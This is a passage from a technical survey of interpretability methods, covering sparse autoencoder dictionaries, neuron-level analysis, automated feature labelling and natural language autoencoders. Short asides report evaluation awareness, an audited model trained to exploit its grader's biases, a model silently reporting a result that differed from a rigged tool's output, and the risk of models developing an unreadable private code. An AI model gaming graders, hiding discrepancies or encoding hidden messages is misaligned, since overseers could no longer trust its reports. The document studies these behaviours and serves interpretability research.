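Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct both tokens perfectly. But on "snake" the first has two active latents and the second has only one, and the second also has a smaller L1 penalty. Training for sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "snake", an effect called absorption.

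Training can get there gradually. Adding a tenth of the vector a to the snake latent's direction lowers the value of the S latent on "snake" to 0.9 and raises that of the snake latent to about 1.005. The sum falls from 2 to 1.905, and every further step in the same direction lowers it again. Dorrell proves more generally that, under an L1 penalty and with an encoder that finds the best possible codes, a dictionary cannot be optimal if it contains a latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two have the same direction.

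Absorption causes practical problems. Someone who uses the S latent as a detector will miss "snake", and removing that latent's direction whenever it fires will leave "snake" untouched. Someone who steers with the snake latent will also push the model towards words that start with S.

Splitting occurs when specific latents replace a general latent in all of its cases. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary replaced a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general latent remains but means "none of the specific ones".

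He checked his condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 latents on text like the training data, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent fired only on French loan words in English text, but it fired so widely in French that it was always on when a certain grammatical latent was. A dictionary may therefore lack general latents alongside their special cases because of how it was trained, so this is not evidence that the network lacks such hierarchies.

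Under the L1 penalty, a dictionary with more latents splits features more. If two latents with different directions reconstruct an activation, their values add up to more than the activation's length, just as two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A single latent in the activation's direction can reconstruct it with a value equal to that length. Given enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one for every distinct direction in which activations lie, however many features the network has.

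### Dictionaries that disagree

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that the latents a dictionary learns depend on its random starting values. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the latents matched between runs with different starting values. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Concepts that vary continuously may contribute to this instability, because many different sets of directions can approximate a curve about equally well.

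The features a dictionary finds also depend on its size. In the same year, Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger dictionaries captured information that smaller ones missed entirely, while others combined several concepts. When the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no dictionary size gives a network's basic units.

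With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether a dictionary finds them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features, counting a feature as recovered if a learned direction closely matched it. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents per input, but only 23.4% with 50. Extra active latents make reconstruction easier, probably because many combinations of wrong directions can then add up to the right activation, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error could easily choose the worse setting.

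Other evidence suggests that the usual scores can't show whether a dictionary has found the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions that keep some components frozen at random values. On activations from real language models, the partly random versions matched the fully trained ones on all the standard measures. The paper also reports that, on artificial data, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

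### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries should vary in this way even if a network has one true set of features. A dictionary with m latents cannot hold all M features when m is smaller than M. Their recovery principle is that it will hold the most common ones, provided that its number of active latents is appropriate. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary whose reconstruction error is close to the best possible then approximately recovers every feature for which

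pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Roughly, a dictionary could keep the m most common features and accept the error from leaving out the rest. Getting a sufficiently common feature wrong would add more error than that, so a near-optimal dictionary cannot do it.

The guarantee is weak. If the share of inputs containing a feature falls with the square of the feature's rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, m, and guaranteeing ten times as many would take a dictionary 100 times the size. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

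They extend the principle to general and specific features, but there it determines only when the latents fire, not their directions. In the snake example, a + b equals 1.5a + (b − 0.5a), so a dictionary could use b − 0.5a as its snake direction and raise the value of the S latent from 1 to 1.5 to compensate. Both latents would still fire on the right words, but steering with this snake latent would push the model away from words that start with S.

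Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the principle and tested them on two embedding models, from Google and Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of 90 million texts, with 32 active latents in the smallest and 128 in the largest. The predictions were:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a close match at all five larger sizes. More common latents were more likely to reappear.
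- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, for example when one dictionary used only datasets built from Wikipedia and the other used none. With principal components in place of latents, the median was 1% and the highest figure 15%.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For word prefixes, cities and biological species, latents identified the known categories best, on average, in the two largest dictionaries.

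The third prediction implies that a general latent lost through splitting should eventually return. The prefix "a" in the Google model is an example. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired:

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

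Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents. For example, a "pet" feature might have "dog" and "cat" as special cases. With one latent, a dictionary does best with a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can have a latent for each feature. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules and the features atoms.

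The return of the "a" latent may depend less on dictionary size than the table suggests, because the larger dictionaries also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

Matches between dictionaries also don't show that the network uses the matched directions. Both dictionaries describe the same network's vectors for text, and a strong pattern in the text could produce the same latent twice without the network using it. The comparison with principal components makes it less likely that similar data explain all the overlap, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the directions. Between the two models' largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, fired on closely similar texts.

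### Which results conflict

The results on random seeds and on size are closer than they look. Thirty percent of 131,072 latents is about 39,000, while 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900. A large dictionary includes many rare features, whose recovery the principle does not guarantee, so a low percentage of its latents could match even if it contains many stable ones. The models also differ, since Paulo and Belrose studied activations inside a language model at single tokens. None of the three tests by Peng and colleagues changes only the seed. A clearer comparison would train several dictionaries on one model, changing only the seed, and count the matches separately for common and rare latents.

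Whether dictionaries count as stable from run to run can also depend on the measure. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues that found TopK dictionaries fairly stable, based on how similar their directions were, but runs with similar directions can still produce different codes.

The fall from 98.4% to 23.4% fits the recovery principle, which requires an appropriate number of active latents. It also shows that recovery depends heavily on this number, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. The 7–9% figure could also fit the principle if the recovered features were the most common ones, but the percentage doesn't show which features were recovered.

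Leask and colleagues disagree with Peng and colleagues about what larger dictionaries contain. Leask and colleagues broke latents from a large dictionary into more general parts and took this as evidence that those latents were not basic. Peng and colleagues broke latents from small dictionaries into latents from their largest one. For example, a latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary for the Google model fired on the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. But Peng and colleagues treated the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so their decomposition cannot test whether those latents are themselves mixtures.

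Dorrell and Peng et al. also make opposite predictions about dictionary size, because they analyse different training objectives. Dorrell's L1 penalty always rewards a smaller sum of values, so merging helps at any dictionary size. Peng et al. fix the maximum number of active latents and minimise only reconstruction error, so merging has no benefit if that maximum is high enough. Their largest dictionary for the Google model contained 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents, including "Music" with "Jazz" and "Jazz" with "John Coltrane". Dorrell found no such pairs in the GPT-2 dictionary, but he counted only pairs in which the specific latent never fired without the general one, while Peng et al. looked for correlations. Training both kinds of autoencoder on the same activations, at several sizes and levels of sparsity, would show how much the objective matters.

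### Neurons as rival units

A dictionary depends on its seed and size because it is a second network trained to describe the first. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the first network's neurons are good enough units. They use "neuron" to mean a unit in the intermediate layer of a perceptron. Each neuron calculates a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. Like a transcoder's latent, a neuron has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it writes, but the original network's training has already set both.

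In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He had helped produce some of that evidence in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions with fewer neurons, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car. He saw no sign that these smaller versions packed unrelated concepts together.

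In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. His preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this growth into neighbouring territory, which explains well why one neuron responds to all three. But a person who saw only texts with "iy" and texts with "do it yourself" might reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes, because these usually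 add looser associations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small perceptrons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. An AI agent also wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text, succeeding 95% of the time. This comparison is easy because random text rarely resembles the concept.

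*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of neurons' outputs by two Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated texts. It also does not rule out a neuron that adds one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

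Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Even if every neuron is readable, a researcher looking for the network's representation of one concept may still have to find a group of neurons and work out how they combine.

Researchers disagree about how large such groups get. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers.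 In Goodfire's test, the model kept 320 expert neurons per layer, but Goodfire also left intact each layer's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting the shared experts' neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

For comparison, each of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents per token. The comparison is loose because those dictionaries describe the residual stream at a single layer and leave out much of the variance. Still, a shorter list of active units is one of a dictionary's main benefits, and the neurons of ordinary models such as Gemma 3 don't provide it.

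inneratom-ai also questions how selective the experts' neurons really are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because each expert received only certain tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. In the model that Goodfire tested, the choice of expert depends less on what the token is, so the same explanation may not apply. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that results of this kind depend on the texts used, and suggests tests with gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same objection applies to dictionaries, as Dorrell's results on French text and code show.

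If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, there is less reason to train dictionaries on perceptron activations, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. The case for dictionaries of the residual stream is stronger. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has a single clear function. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but none among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

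In practice, the choice between neurons and trained methods depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without labelled examples or further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

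## How a feature gets its label

A language model can label a latent by reading texts that make the latent fire strongly (Section 4). The label is a hypothesis about when the latent fires, and researchers test it by using it to predict firing on other texts. The test score is evidence only about when the latent fires.

### From top examples to a score

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies a typical version of the procedure to 200 randomly chosen latents from each of its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B:

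1. Run a large collection of text through the network and keep up to 15 passages on which the latent reaches its highest values.
2. Ask a language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. Give another copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 test passages, and have it predict which ones activate the latent. Half of them do, at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that do not.

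The share of correct predictions is the detection score. Guessing would give 0.5, and the latents of one fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90.

Two variants are common. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge model decides whether the latent fired on those tokens. In simulation, which is the oldest variant and needs the most compute, a model predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

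A detection score can make a label look more accurate than it would be on ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on 1 in 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge accepts 90% of the passages that activate it and 10% of those that don't. The detection score is 0.9, but in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages the judge accepts would activate the latent.

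### Why the strongest examples mislead

A wrong label can also score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show example passages and labels for latents in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. For one latent, all five passages contain names that start with "Kre", such as Kreber and Kreiger, but the label describes words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal. The label scored 0.961 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5, probably because random tokens rarely resemble either "Re" or "Kre". Another latent's passages were all about the company Procter & Gamble, but its label described short fragments of words and scored 0.713. So a low score may mean that the label is bad, even if the latent has a clear meaning.

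The test passages determine which mistakes a score can reveal. For example, a latent might fire on all French text, but most strongly on recipes, which make up a fifth of the French passages. The table shows how often each of three descriptions would correctly predict whether this latent fires if a judge applied it perfectly. Each test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't.

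| Description | Strongest passages and random English | All strengths and random English | All strengths and Spanish or Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French recipes" | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| "Text in a Romance language" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "French text" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first test can't distinguish between the descriptions. Adding weaker activations shows which description is too narrow, and adding near misses shows which is too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for labels similarly. They consider a label weakly supported if it is based only on selected examples, and moderately supported if it predicts when the feature fires on unseen texts. For stronger support, they require tests on near misses and a deliberate search for counterexamples.

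Testing a label on a second collection of text can reveal mistakes that no test on the first would. The label "French loan words" for Dorrell's GPT-2 latent in Section 5 would have passed every test on English passages but failed on French ones.

### What triggers a latent and what it does

These labels all describe what triggers a latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish them from labels that describe what a latent contributes to the model's output. A latent's trigger and effect can differ, as with the neuron from Section 5 that adds the name "John" in texts on two unrelated subjects. Detecting a concept requires knowing the trigger, while steering with the latent requires knowing the effect.

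One way to describe an effect is the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much a direction would promote that token in the model's output. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of token w for a vector v is

u_w·(Jv)

Here u_w is the vector the model uses to score token w at its output. Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one entry of the final layer's activations changes with one entry of the current layer's, averaged over many texts and later positions.

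A single token is often an incomplete label. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon", but the J-lens can show only "black". The paper's method has the model complete these first tokens into candidate phrases. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and compares the vector's effect with that of the original activation. This comparison ignores how likely the model was to write the phrase, so familiar phrases get no advantage at this stage.

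Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. The correct phrase was among the top ten results in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts on average, or 54.5% with a newer lens instead of the J-lens. The figure was 21.7% for a method that needs a list of concepts in advance. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the correct phrase was not among the candidates.

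### Labels for random networks and random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues tested whether latents from untrained networks score badly, as they should if high scores show that a network has learned the labelled concepts. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In a second, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. They trained dictionaries on each version and scored 100 latents per dictionary by fuzzing.

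In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same embedding twice. Latents from this control scored close to 0.5, while the printed examples from the trained network ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

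A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and that a random network preserves this structure. If a token's vector is a sum of a few components, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂) + … + zₘ(Waₘ)

The directions have changed but the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on have not, so a dictionary can still recover them. In one untrained network, a latent fired on the word "trainers". Labelling the latent with that word would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the network had learned anything about trainers.

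The describing model sometimes added a meaning that the latent did not have. Another latent from a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the model labeled it as being about people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random networks that the average scores did not reflect. Latents from random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. In trained networks, latents at later layers fired on a wider range, and some of these broad latents still had labels that predicted their activation well. Such a label is much better evidence of learning than a label for a single word. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not establish that a dictionary has captured what a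 trained network learned. They do not claim that dictionaries fail to capture it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the partly random dictionaries from Section 5 on a trained network. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The latents in this version averaged 0.88 on detection, close to the 0.90 average for latents in fully trained dictionaries.

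This result is only limited evidence against labels, because detection tests only when a latent fires. That depends on the encoder, which training could adjust freely. The decoder directions were also not fully random. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The experiment does show that an accurate label is weak evidence about the decoder direction, so a latent that fires reliably on French might still be a poor choice for making a text more French.

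A version with a random encoder is a better test of labels. Training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fired. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7, so even a random direction can sometimes get a label that scores well. But the fully trained latents averaged 0.90 out of a possible 1, so at least two-thirds of them must have scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore clearly improved how well labels worked.

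### Natural language autoencoders

The methods so far give a direction or latent a short label, but one activation usually contains many features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn a whole activation into a few short paragraphs.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the network under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation x in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate of the activation, R(z). Training makes the squared error

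‖x − R(z)‖²

as small as possible on average. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the text. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely. Nobody has to label the activations.

The objective does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The summaries alone explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished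 autoencoders explained 60–80%.

The explanations have helped researchers diagnose faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the explanations long before the model began its answer, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

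The researchers tested for a private code by rewording the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Invented details are a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims about the input text from the explanations and check them against the text. A substantial share were false, and this stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting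 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

These checks work because the input text is available for comparison, but there is no such record for a claim about what the model believes, such as that it is being tested. The researchers checked such claims indirectly, by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. In every evaluation, explanations that mentioned testing became less common or stayed equally common, although several differences were within the noise. This suggests that the explanations track something real, but not that their frequency measures how strongly the model suspects a test.

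The verbaliser may also add information that did not come from the activation. In one experiment, the researchers studied a model that another team had trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it. The explanations sometimes named a fictional study of these biases that had been in the model's training data but not in the autoencoder's. This is useful to an auditor, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so the information could have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

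### Generating text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write examples instead of explanations. Activation inversion usually means recovering the content of an activation as text, as in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026). The November 2026 method starts from any direction v, whether or not it comes from a real activation, and writes a text x to maximise

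s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over the tokens t

where hₜ(x) is the activation of the network under study at token t. The writing model starts as a copy of that network. It first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for a higher s. The network itself provides the score, so no second trained model has to judge the text. Anyone can check a result by running the text through the network, and a text that has nothing to do with the direction will score poorly.

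The researchers trained one such model for Qwen3.6-27B, using English web text and dictionary directions. On new activations, one generated text per activation reached an average cosine of 0.80, with the part that all activations share subtracted. The best passage in a search of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. The generated texts were about as fluent as the originals.

A contrast direction normally gets its name from the positive and negative sets, so an independent reading of it is especially useful. De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed differences in means for 334 concepts, each from 48 positive and 48 negative texts. They also used 119 steering vectors for behaviours, which another method had trained on pairs of statements. A judge model saw eight texts per vector and chose among ten possible concepts:

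| Source of the texts | Differences in means identified | Behaviour vectors identified |
|---|---|---|
| Generated to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of J-lens tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| New texts known to express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

There was no statistically significant difference between the first two methods on either kind of vector. But choosing from ten options is easier than writing a label, and it would not reveal a confound. If a direction for French also encoded formality, the generated texts would probably be in formal French, and the judge would still choose "French". A person reading the texts might notice the formality.

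In a separate dictionary of 131,000 latents, eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of the 512 latents tested. For 31%, the best text activated the latent more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens. Another 6.5% did not activate in any of 64 attempts. Failures were much more common for latents that respond to positions in lists and tables than for those that respond to topics.

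Strong examples still did not produce good labels. Descriptions based on the generated texts picked out only 38% of the passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary passages, but were better at rejecting passages that did not activate it. They were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to their objective, which rewards the single best match and so produces texts that resemble one another. "French recipes" in the earlier table has the same problem.

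The method can also label a trigger and its effect separately. The researchers trained small additions to Qwen, each of which measures the activation along one direction and writes another direction in response. One made the word "Norway" lead to "rage, hate, destroy". For 32 additions with a trigger word, 69% of the texts generated from the measuring direction named the trigger's theme, and 85% of those from the writing direction contained a word from the response. Both figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts named it.

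### Active during a behaviour, or about it

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a latent fires may not describe what the latent represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) counts an internal pattern of activity as a representation only if it stands for something else. Williams and colleagues (Section 1) also don't count every such pattern as a representation.

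By this definition, a latent that fires whenever a model flatters a user may not represent the concept of sycophancy. It could represent the fact that the user has just stated an opinion, or it could help produce enthusiastic wording without representing anything. Testing it on more flattering replies would not distinguish these possibilities. It would be better to test it on sincere praise and on texts that discuss flattery without containing any, such as a historian's account of a king's advisers. If the latent fires on flattery but not on discussions of it, "active during flattery" is a safer label than "sycophancy". The same caution applies to a contrast direction computed from sycophantic and honest replies, since both sets consist of behaviour.

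Chalmers also distinguishes a concept from a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, a list of active latents does not show whether the network is treating it as a fact, a goal or a supposition, and these have very different consequences for safety.

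Natural language autoencoders can at least express propositions, but their explanations still need interpreting. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the explanation at that token referred to deception. Earlier explanations had not, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

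## Telling a feature from its neighbours

A label can describe a latent accurately and still fail to single it out, because other latents may fit the same label. Templeton and colleagues listed the five most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", using their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They responded to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
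- words in phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as the Königin-Luise-Brücke
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu

A researcher who read only texts about this bridge could give all five latents the same label, and the label would correctly predict that each one fires on those texts. To tell the latents apart, the researcher needs texts on which they fire differently, such as an article about another bridge.

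### One label for many latents

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision and measures it in the labels experts wrote for 722 latents. The latents came from dictionaries for two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

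This ambiguity can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of 722 equally likely latents takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n latents share a label, someone who reads it still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average of log₂ n over all 722 latents is 2.85 bits, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely latents (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The amount varies widely between latents, and 129 had a label to themselves, so the label alone identifies them.

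Some of this ambiguity would not matter in practice, because anyone who looks up a latent normally knows its model and layer. Knowing the model helps only a little, since McCann's figures for each model imply that the labels leave about 3.4 bits of ambiguity in Gemma and 1.5 in Pythia, or about 2.7 on average. The layer matters more. The "plural nouns" latents came from 18 places, each a single component of one layer. If they were spread evenly, a reader who knew the place would have five or six candidates instead of 101. By the same calculation, the 15 most common labels would still leave at least 0.8 bits on average, or just under two candidates, so mixing places could account for at most about 2 of the 2.85 bits. Latents in the same place can also share a label. For example, ten labelled "she" came from a single place, as did nine labelled "he".

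The choice of latents probably also raised the figure. Most of the common labels concern singular and plural, so these latents were more alike than a random sample would be. But McCann counted only identical labels as matches, so "plural nouns" did not match "plural subjects". The sample also left out most of the latents in each dictionary, and some of those would fit the same labels.

The experts had noticed some of the differences. Their notes on individual "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages, but their labels, which average three words, omit these details. Longer labels would have removed some of the collisions.

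McCann expected machine-written labels to collide even more often. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 2,000 latents from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so a mixture of layers can't explain the results. It measured how often latents with very different directions had very similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for labels by the paper's own model, which was trained to write them. During training, this model proposed several labels for a latent, and another model wrote texts to match each one. The first model then became more likely to produce labels whose texts activated the latent more strongly.

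These rates can't be compared with McCann's 82%, which counts latents with at least one identical label, but they show that the number of collisions depends heavily on the labeller. For two of the latents, the default labels were "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained model labelled the first as HTML and CSS styling and the second as code that fills or migrates a database. The test does not cover the hardest cases because it considers only latents whose directions are far apart.

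### Scoring a label against its rivals

A detection score measures how well a label predicts when its latent fires. It cannot reveal a collision, where two latents have the same label. McCann proves that two such latents get the same score if they fire on the same test texts. Even when they fire on different texts, the negative examples are usually random passages, which rarely activate similar latents, so the test rarely checks whether the label distinguishes between them.

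McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which takes its negative examples from those rivals. To score the label of latent A:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each latent in the dictionary.
2. Find the eight latents whose activation overlaps most with A's. The overlap with latent B is the number of texts that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. This ratio is called the Jaccard similarity.
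3. For each rival B, draw four pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates A but not B, and the other activates B but not A.
4. Give a judge model A's label and ask how likely A is to fire on each text.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates A, and average it over the rivals.

Suppose feature A fires on French recipes and feature B fires on French news. The label "French text" fits both, so the judge can only guess, and the label scores about 0.5 against B. The label "French recipes" would score 1.

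McCann did not run this test. Step 3 fails if the rival latent fires on every text that activates the latent being tested, as a "music" latent might for a "jazz" latent. Large dictionaries can contain many such pairs (Section 5). A low score can also result from a flaw in the dictionary rather than the label, since no label could distinguish two near-duplicate latents.

An alternative in the same paper takes less compute. It divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, so "plural nouns" would keep only a hundredth of its score. This works only if nobody tries to game the score, because adding a different meaningless word to each label would remove the penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't prescribe a formula, but they also count a description as strongly supported only if it distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

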